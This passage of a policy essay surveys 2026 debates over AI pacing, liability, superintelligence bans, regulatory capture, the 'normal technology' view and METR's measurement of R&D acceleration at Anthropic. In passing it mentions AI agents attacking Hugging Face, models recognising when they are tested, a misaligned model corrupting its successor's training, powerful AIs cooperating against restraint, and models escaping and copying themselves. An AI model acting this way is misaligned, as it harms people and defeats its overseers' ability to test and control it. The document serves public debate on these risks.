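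But Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Three months earlier, Amodei had written that government should have the legal power to block dangerous deployments, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. His November plan would also give regulators more power. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide* (2026) presented it as letting the government decide which models reach the market. These proposals don't answer Karpf's narrower complaint that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would give it an advantage over its competitors.

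The argument that a company has no authority to set the pace of AI development for everyone applies to racing as much as to slowing down. A company that releases a stronger model every few months is also setting that pace. Until governments act, someone in the industry will set it, so the argument is a reason to pass laws and doesn't justify the companies' current speed.

### Karpf's alternative: make carelessness expensive

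Karpf wants the government to hold AI companies liable when their products hack websites, and to enforce the penalties strictly. He argues that companies would then slow themselves down to avoid being "fined out of existence". He also cites Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could enforce regulations against the industry much more aggressively. The advantages of this approach are that officials would not need to know the right pace in advance and that the penalties would apply even to companies that never signed a pledge.

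Legal liability works less well for the largest harms, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. For example, if a company worth $100 billion is considering a release with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion. If the release would earn $2 billion, the company gains by going ahead.

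Karpf has a partial answer, because his example is hacking. If the faults that could cause a catastrophe first show up in small incidents, heavy fines for those incidents would push companies to fix the faults early. The fines would fail with a model that behaved well until it could do great damage.

Mowshowitz considers liability vital but insufficient. Amodei takes almost the same position. He opposes weakening existing liability law, says that obeying an AI statute should not protect a company from lawsuits, and wants regulation as well. Amodei and Karpf are closer on this point than Karpf's rhetoric suggests.

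### Not building superintelligence

A more radical group rejects the assumption that the companies should be heading for superintelligence at any speed. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban that would last until scientists broadly agree on safety and the public consents. CAIS noted that five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from left and right supported the call. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both signed it. Bengio said in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that scientists must first work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", and that the public needs a much stronger say.

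The prohibition differs from Amodei's position on the burden of proof. Amodei believes that safe AI is possible and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The prohibition would bar developers from starting until they had persuaded people outside the company. If Pachocki is right that no theory predicts how these systems will behave and that models can recognise when they are being tested, no developer could meet that standard today.

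This has some public support. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the institute published in 2025, 64% wanted work on superhuman AI either suspended until it is proven safe or banned outright, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The institute campaigns for such a ban, and the figure combines support for two different policies.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He announced the plan on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The bill he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, and some violations could bring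 up to 20 years in prison. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, says the bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against building superintelligence anywhere.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) includes statements from supporters who work at the companies the bill would restrain. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, objected to gambling on a technology that could turn out very well or very badly. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

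The Sanders-Casar bill's definition of superintelligence is a problem even for people who share the bill's aim. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the term to any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Models already on sale arguably fit that description, although most people use "superintelligence" for something far beyond them. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) objects that the bill would bring comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing. A narrower definition would reduce this problem but not remove it, because enforcing any ban would still require officials to monitor what developers do with large amounts of computing power.

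The prohibition's supporters also have to explain how its conditions could be met. If Pachocki is right that researchers will probably need more powerful AI to work out how AI generalizes, a strict ban could block the research needed to lift it. A looser ban would have to specify how capable the AI used for that research could be.

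## The case that the warnings serve the companies

Sanders and Karpf want more from the companies than Amodei has offered, but David Sacks thinks Amodei is already asking the government for too much and hopes to get it through the warnings. Sacks is a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means regulation that comes to serve the firms it regulates, for example by keeping out competitors. When Amodei outlined legislation in his second pacing essay, Sacks called that regulatory capture too.

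If the warnings serve the companies, that would explain why the leading AI companies are asking for limits on competition, even though most businesses have fought such limits (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more.

### Stigler, and the bootleggers and Baptists

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, is the classic statement of this idea. It argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit, contrary to the common assumption that governments regulated industries to protect the public. A few firms that each stand to gain millions will organize and fund campaigns, while millions of customers who each lose a few dollars will not. Stigler thought an industry may want the government to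 subsidize it, control who enters its market, hold back substitute products (butter producers wanted to suppress margarine) or help fix prices, and critics of the AI companies allege a version of each.

A standard example of regulatory capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major long-distance airline in 40 years, as the columnist Erick Erickson recalled in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Firms can also capture an agency by corrupting its staff. *Regulatory Capture* (2026) describes the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling in the United States. Before the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, its staff had accepted meals, gifts and sometimes illegal payments from the drilling companies, which got lax inspections. Sacks mainly accuses Anthropic of wanting strict rules that keep out newcomers, as the airlines had.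 But he also hints at the drillers' kind of capture when he says that METR, the evaluator Amodei proposed to place inside AI companies, is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent.

In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained why such rules often have moral support. When a town bans Sunday sales of alcohol, Baptists support the ban because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support it because it closes the legal shops for a day. Because the Baptists argue for the ban in public, the bootleggers can profit from it without saying anything, and neither group has to deceive anyone.

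The Baptists in Yandle's story may be right about drink, but the story is a reason to look closely at how a rule works. Both the Baptists and the bootleggers want the shops shut, but only the Baptists want the police to arrest people who sell whiskey out of a car. Similarly, a provision that burdens an AI company's rivals without making anyone safer would look designed to serve that company.

A company can sincerely believe its warnings and also benefit from them. In March 2026 Sacks allowed that Anthropic's motives might be ideological, but he called its policy a form of capture because it "creates moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome", according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). This criticism is about the policy's effects, so it would apply even if everyone at Anthropic were sincere. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*,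 thought Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were not faking their concern.

### Hype

Some critics think the warnings are advertising, because a product that might endanger civilization must be powerful, and investors pay for powerful products. Quartz read Amodei's January essay as partly a positioning statement, perhaps sincere but with "marketing-grade" timing, because Anthropic updated its chatbot the same day. The timing is weak evidence, since a company that often updates its products will have an update near almost any essay. Karpf makes the more substantial point that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion market as it prepared to list its shares.

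If the companies only wanted hype, they would talk about how powerful their models are and avoid anything that might delay sales. Amodei's request that the government be able to block releases doesn't fit that motive well. Some investors also think the warnings are bad for business. One of them, Gavin Baker, complained on the podcast Sacks co-hosts that Amodei was feeding public hostility to AI, which has contributed to opposition to new data centers (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). The warnings could impress investors while alarming voters, but then it is unclear whether the company gains overall.

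### Fixed costs and small companies

Sacks made a more precise objection to the November proposals. He said they would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell a single family of models, but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. In July, Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen had similarly argued in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts needed for certification, while startups and open-source developers would have a much harder time.

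Suppose, using invented figures, that complying with a law costs $20 million a year, whatever the company's size. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales and 20% for one with $100 million. The expense would barely affect the large company but might wipe out the small one's entire profit. The large company might even support the law, because losing a competitor could be worth more to it than $20 million.

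The result changes if the law has a threshold. The table gives the cost as a share of revenue under three versions of the law.

| Company | No exemption | Exempt if revenue is under $500 million | Exempt unless it trains a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million, adapts existing models | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| $100 million, trains a frontier model | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| $600 million, trains a frontier model | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
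| $20 billion, trains a frontier model | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A revenue threshold exempts the smallest companies, so the law slightly handicaps the giant instead of giving it an advantage over them. But the threshold also penalizes growth, because a company that goes from $499 million to $501 million in revenue owes another $20 million a year. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it has to reach about $600 million before it is as profitable as it was just below the threshold. A threshold based on the model exempts companies that adapt other people's models, but not the small challenger that trains its own, which is the company an incumbent would most like to stop.

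Whether a law favors the big labs depends heavily on how it is drafted. Amodei replied to critics in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. He said many of the rules it had favored exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or applied only to the most advanced models. Clark also argued, in a post quoted by The Decoder, that simple rules with such thresholds could benefit "the entire ecosystem". If these exemptions become law, most of Sacks's custom models would be exempt.

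Startups below the threshold might still lose their protection, even if no one plans it. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, particularly those that users can download and customize until few guardrails remain. As AI gets cheaper, a company well below the threshold may be able to build something dangerous, and lawmakers would then have a legitimate reason to lower it.

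Kahn thinks regulation and competition can coexist. He cites a quip by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, and notes that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Kahn grants that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. But the comparison makes regulation look somewhat more compatible with competition than it would be in AI, because a restaurant serves people nearby, so no chain can take every customer, whereas one AI model can serve the whole world.

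### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, compete with the models that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Doescher (2026) argued in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic needs AI to remain an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Good free models clearly threaten that oligopoly.

An approval regime could keep open-weight models off the market even if compliance cost nothing. A regulator might ask developers to show that they can detect misuse and withdraw a model if something goes wrong. Anthropic can do this with a model on its own servers, but a developer can't once it has published the weights. Users can also train away the safeguards of an open-weight model.

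That helps to explain why Sacks objects even to mild proposals. Hassabis modeled his standards body on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf. Sacks called it a "Trojan horse", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026), because he expects voluntary standards to become mandatory and put open models at a disadvantage. The label implies concealment, but Hassabis's plan openly allows voluntary reviews to become a condition of selling a model later. Sacks is right to judge the plan by what it could become. Whether it would exclude open models depends on what the reviews require.

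He had made a related complaint in July about people who call Chinese open models tainted by stolen intellectual property. In remarks quoted in *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he said that scaring developers away from these models would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI. The American companies Thinking Machines and Cursor had built on one such model, Kimi K2.5.

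Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while addressing their specific risks. He also doubts that these models do much to spread power, since training and running them still takes a lot of computation. Sacks described the underlying disagreement well when he wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies think it is too powerful to centralize.

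Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers would want nearly the same rule for open models. Nobody can take back model weights once they are published, which is a real safety reason to restrict the most dangerous models, but any restriction also removes a cheap competitor. The commercial motive would be easier to identify if a company asked for limits on open models much weaker than the ones it sells.

### Permission to coordinate

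Companies that agree to slow down can spend less on research and keep selling their current models for longer. Within about a day of Amodei's September essay, Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Amodei helped Sacks's case by writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant that being careful wouldn't put any company at a disadvantage, but a customer might take it to mean that the companies wouldn't have to compete as hard.

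The legal worry is real, however. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Eight days after Amodei's essay came out, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that four consumers were accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, of agreeing to slow AI. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the alleged victims include paying subscribers. The complaint does not prove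 that an agreement exists, but it makes it hard to argue that the companies invented the legal risk.

A cartel would want broad permission to coordinate and little supervision. Amodei has proposed evaluators inside each company and a role for the government in the companies' discussions, which would make a secret deal on prices harder. These proposals don't entirely remove the suspicion, because government supervision can also protect existing companies from competition, as it did when the Civil Aeronautics Board kept new airlines out of the market.

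### Distant dangers and present costs

Other critics suspect that warnings about the future draw attention away from harms that could cost the companies money now. Lawmakers who spend their time on rogue superintelligence have less time for copyright, privacy or faulty products. If these critics are right, the companies should readily accept laws against catastrophe but concede little in lawsuits.

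Erickson focused on liability. Audits are a fixed cost, he wrote, but liability grows with what a product does, and Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability. (Erickson said that Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of the column.) Sacks went further and accused the companies of seeking an approval process that would supersede product liability. But Amodei rejected any such protection from lawsuits in his November essay. A company hoping to trade audits for immunity would be unlikely to reject immunity unprompted, though the bills Anthropic supports will be better evidence than Amodei's essays.

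Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied capture by large AI companies and found some support for the worry about present harms. The most common mechanisms they identified included shaping the public debate and evading or stretching antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor law. But the most common justifications for capture were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest is at stake. These are much closer to Sacks's arguments than to Amodei's. If the study is right, warnings of catastrophe are not the main way AI companies escape the law.

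### Sacks's challenge

Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they are the frontier, so if they don't want superintelligence to exist, they can "agree not to build it". In his view, they can slow down whenever they like but shouldn't expect an antitrust waiver or an approval regime in return. In an interview covered in 华尔街见闻's *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, he called the two companies a duopoly and said that making products safe is a company's basic duty, not something to bargain with. He also told reporters that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. But someone who thinks the fear is justified could equally challenge the companies to agree not to build superintelligence.

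The challenge is fair for anything a company can do alone. Amodei partly met it by committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for a law or for other companies. Anthropic has also delayed training and pushed back releases, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, as Kahn reported. Neither company received a waiver to do this.

Amodei replies that a company that slows down alone changes little, because rivals a few months behind soon take over the frontier. He wrote, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Sacks and Amodei could both be right for a while, because the two leading companies could slow down until a third caught up.

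Sacks also can't easily tell the two companies to "agree" not to build a product while dismissing their antitrust worries, because antitrust law covers that kind of agreement between companies that dominate a market. He could consistently ask each company to stop on its own.

He added that if the companies demanded rules they had designed themselves, it would show the whole campaign to be "just another bid for regulatory capture". But a company would ask for a law whether it wanted to burden its rivals or sincerely believed that no company could slow down alone without falling too far behind. The request is therefore poor evidence of either motive, and the contents of the proposed law are much better evidence.

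### How much a motive matters

In 2025, when Amodei opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* advised skepticism whenever the head of an incumbent firm calls for more regulation. It is sensible to trust such a speaker less, but that doesn't make what the speaker says false.

As another example with invented numbers, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a serious danger is close. A company with nothing to gain would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not, so its warning should raise the outsider's estimate to about 69%. A company that profits from alarm might also warn 90% of the time if the danger were real, but 60% of the time if it were not, so its warning should raise the estimate only to about 27%. The profit motive removes most of the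 warning's value as evidence, but the estimate still does not fall below 20%, so the motive is no reason to conclude that the danger is probably unreal.

The same applies to Sacks. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* mocked him for worrying about Anthropic's regulatory capture rather than his own, since he made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. Such investors often gain from light regulation. But anyone can check the arithmetic in his argument about fixed costs, so his investments hardly affect whether it is right.

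A speaker's motives matter more when outsiders cannot check the claim. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen reported that the attack needs impractical amounts of computing power, according to outside experts, but that it alarmed cryptographers enough for them to form an emergency review group. Outsiders can follow that discussion without trusting Anthropic. Pachocki, by contrast, bases his forecast of recursive self-improvement on internal results that he has not described. VandeHei and Allen also reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, but outsiders cannot test those models. Given the companies' commercial interest, outsiders have good reason to discount such claims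 until someone independent has seen the evidence.

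## The case that the danger is overstated or misplaced

Someone who trusts the companies' sincerity can still think they are warning about the wrong thing. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make the most careful version of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan are computer scientists at Princeton, and Bommasani is at Stanford. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change, so most of the preparation has to happen outside the AI companies.

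Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to a capable model changing society. They say many AI executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who treat slowing model development as the main way to keep people safe. Others take only the obstacles seriously and want AI to fit existing professions and rules. Kapoor and colleagues reject both views, and give resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as an example of the problem with the second.

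### From a capable model to its effects

The argument dates from April 2025, when the Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that people can and should stay in control of AI as a tool, and that its largest effects would take decades. By "normal" they did not mean unimportant, since they also counted electricity and the internet as normal.

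They distinguished three steps, which are inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a legal research tool. Creating a better language model is invention, building the tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt it throughout their work is diffusion. A company can finish the first step when the other two have barely begun.

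Testing causes much of the delay. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 discussion with Cotra, Narayanan said that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks in real organizations, where people are reluctant to be test subjects and mistakes can have serious consequences. One example in the essay is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's own tests, but in hospitals missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

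Medicine also shows how one slow step can hold up the rest. Suppose a new drug takes four years to find and eight years to test and approve (these figures are invented).

| | Finding the drug | Testing and approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years |
| AI makes the search 100 times faster | 2 weeks | 8 years | about 8 years |
| Testing takes half as long, without AI | 4 years | 4 years | 8 years |
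| Both | 2 weeks | 4 years | about 4 years |

This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Here p is one third, so even an instant search would make the whole process only 1.5 times faster. Trials are slow partly because doctors have to wait to see whether patients relapse or develop side effects.

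AI could still help indirectly, by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail or by simulating some of the tests. Kapoor and colleagues say that once the bottleneck is identified, the next question is how to make drug testing faster. In the example, halving the testing time helps patients as much as making the search a hundred times faster, but an AI company can't shorten testing without regulators and hospitals.

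### Tasks that are hard to check

Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI research escapes these limits, even though it has no clinical trials, because they see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if someone can quickly and reliably check the result. A computer can time a program, for example, so an AI system can try thousands of changes and keep the ones that make the program faster. Open-ended work includes choosing a hypothesis, deciding what evidence would settle it and recognizing when to start over.

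In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research question from each of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The agents completed all the engineering without human help. But the original authors, who graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, firmly rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

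The agents proposed sensible ideas, then abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out faults, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. A second model, working on one of the papers with different software, failed in much the same ways.

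Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were grading AI-written work. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, call the findings tentative and acknowledge that their known position in the debate could have influenced the work. Owen, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also answers no, based on early evidence from a different test.

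How much this slows progress depends on how much of AI research is open-ended. If AI makes half the work a hundred times faster and the rest stays the same, research as a whole goes about twice as fast. If it speeds up 90% of the work by the same factor, research goes about nine times as fast, and a year of today's progress takes roughly six weeks. A real bottleneck can therefore still leave very little time to prepare.

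The bottleneck may also shrink. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) argues that people see AI doing worse at some tasks and wrongly conclude that it isn't improving quickly at them. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. He grants that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, but expects skills learned on checkable tasks to carry over. If Todd is right, the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe would delay automated research but not prevent it. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models, which should help show whether the gap is closing.

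### What the authors have changed

The 2025 essay rejected scenarios of sudden takeoff and called superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. It also held that the speed of progress in AI methods was "not directly relevant" to AI's effects on society, because those effects come mainly from deployment. By November 2026, the first question on the authors' research agenda was how to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. They still expect recursive self-improvement to be harder than most forecasts assume, but they now want early warning in case they are wrong.

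They have also put more emphasis on reform. In 2025 they argued mainly that keeping control of AI required no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They now say adapting to it will take "dramatic institutional change", and they criticize people who defend existing institutions for their own sake. They still hold that organizations limit how fast AI changes society and that resilience should be the main defense against catastrophe.

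### Why resilience comes first

In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan contrast nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands, with resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no equivalent because its core techniques are widely known and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If restrictions delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by only a few months, people need to use that time to strengthen their defenses.

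They also think that relying on a single barrier is dangerous. Narayanan told Cotra that if weak models spread first, defenders can build an "immune system" that grows as the models improve. If a barrier holds for years and then fails, society may face a very strong model without having practiced on weaker ones. He therefore wants safety planners to assume that every model can escape and copy itself.

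They rely most on the precedent of computer security. Automated tools that anyone could download have long found software flaws at a scale no person could match. Defenders used the same tools, with the advantage of deeper access to their own systems, and software companies paid outsiders to report flaws. The authors admit that the transition was painful and that teenagers could at one point knock major websites offline. The comparison is weaker for an AI agent that can find a flaw, exploit it and adapt when defenders respond, because the older tools did only part of that work.

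To make a biological weapon, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA, and governments can track dangerous materials, whether or not the attacker uses AI. But Narayanan does not rule out slowing AI. When Cotra asked him to imagine a trial in which AI enabled random high-school students to make smallpox, he said some version of a pause could be warranted if the evidence was strong enough and a pause would keep the capability from attackers.

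### Those who reject the alarm altogether

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, goes much further than Kapoor and Narayanan. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, he called predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) reports that he put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at 0% and favored existing laws over new AI regulation. He also thinks the warnings themselves do harm. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports him saying that doom predictions "are hurtful", and *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* (Ruberry, 2026) quotes him calling the fears a distraction.

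Huang is right that the high estimates are not scientific measurements. Pachocki says no theory predicts how these systems will behave, so an estimate like Hubinger's, of more than 10%, is an expert's judgment. But without such a theory, Huang can't establish 0% either. His claim also covers only whether the world survives 2030, so it doesn't rule out the botnet that Amodei fears.

Huang takes some nearer risks seriously. Weeks earlier, he said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Nvidia is also working to prevent further breaches by AI agents, according to Hong (2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*).

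Some officials agree with him. Trump calls the fears a hoax. Sacks told CBS News that they were becoming a panic, and he thinks developers already have a duty to make their products safe. But that duty isn't evidence that developers know how to make them safe, and Pachocki disputes that they do.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi object to the idea of superintelligence itself. They trace today's debate to 1990s science fiction, especially Vernor Vinge's stories and essays about a "Singularity", and call it a scandal that the idea still shapes discussion. This history may explain why people find the idea compelling, but it can't show whether AI will speed up its own development.

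### Where slow adoption gives no protection

Slow adoption delays only the effects that depend on adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to change. OpenAI's agents did not have to wait either when they attacked Hugging Face. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about jobs but not about risks, and notes that cars "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

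The AI companies are also a poor example of slow adopters. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users set the pace, and that labs are lightly regulated, skilled with AI and quick to use their own latest models. Cotra similarly argues that automating every job has to wait for the most conservative hospital or law firm, but a disaster can start in a single place. She worries most that companies will use AI almost entirely to build better AI, so the outside world will see little change until very capable systems arrive.

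Narayanan replied that the effects on everyone else would still be gradual, because he believes much of AI's learning has to happen through deployment. But he said he would substantially revise his views if companies' internal records showed AI leading teams, handling procurement and moving significant sums of money. Anthropic's report that Claude writes most of the company's internal code falls short of that, since people may still decide what to build and check the result.

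Even outside the labs, adoption is sometimes fast. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, which they could do without waiting for their hospitals to buy it. The 2025 essay had warned against reading too much into such figures. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) found that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks. If so, some of the institutions that should slow AI's effects are becoming exposed to its failures.

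### Who would have to prepare

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a frontier company could align its own models perfectly and society would still be unprepared, because a criminal could use someone else's model against a hospital. Most of the work they and Narayanan describe falls to others:

- Governments would fund defenses, coordinate their agencies, build early-warning systems and quickly tell vulnerable organizations what to fix.
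- Hospitals, schools, power companies and small public agencies would have experts attack their systems with AI's help, then repair the weaknesses.
- Software maintainers would test and patch their code, with rewards for outsiders who report flaws in more than just technology companies' products.
- Suppliers of synthetic DNA would screen their orders.
- AI companies would still work on alignment, and would accept audits, disclose more and protect outside safety researchers from legal threats. They could also give defenders early access to new models.

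OpenAI's foundation has pledged $25 billion to help society become more resilient to AI, according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). Governments also have a competitive reason to act. RAND, a research organization, argues that AI's value to a country will depend on what remains after the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption.

Institutions that are slow to adopt AI may be just as slow to adopt defenses against it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government is bad at the ordinary policymaking that resilience requires. Suppose a hospital needs 18 months to replace its vulnerable systems, and open-weight models gain a dangerous ability six months after frontier models do. If the hospital starts only when the first frontier model with that ability appears, it is exposed for a year. To prevent this, the hospital could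 start a year earlier, or developers could slow down enough to give it the extra year. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, so their position is compatible with a version of Amodei's pacing in which hospitals and software maintainers, not only alignment researchers, use that time.

But resilience also has a limit. A secure hospital network would not stop a misaligned model inside a lab from corrupting the training of its successor. Cotra also doubts that defenders could rely on some AI systems to restrain others if the most powerful ones were misaligned and cooperated. Much of the preparation for those dangers still has to happen inside the AI companies.

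## Is AI progress speeding up?

How long AI companies have to prepare depends on how fast their models are improving. Amodei and Pachocki expect AI to do a growing share of AI research and so keep speeding up progress. Kapoor and colleagues expect open-ended work, such as choosing what to study, to hold research back even while AI improves quickly at tasks a computer can check.

Both sides can therefore accept that benchmark scores are rising faster than before. They disagree about whether research as a whole is speeding up, and whether the speed-up will compound or level off. Internal figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind became public in October and November 2026, and at first they seem to conflict.

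### Inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from the evaluator METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR saw benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, measurements from several stages of training, data on computing power and staffing, and forecasts for a future model. It also interviewed about 15 employees. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

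Well-specified tasks have clear answers that a benchmark can score. The main published measurement of progress on these tasks is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. According to the figures in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the result depends on how METR analyzes the scores.

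| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

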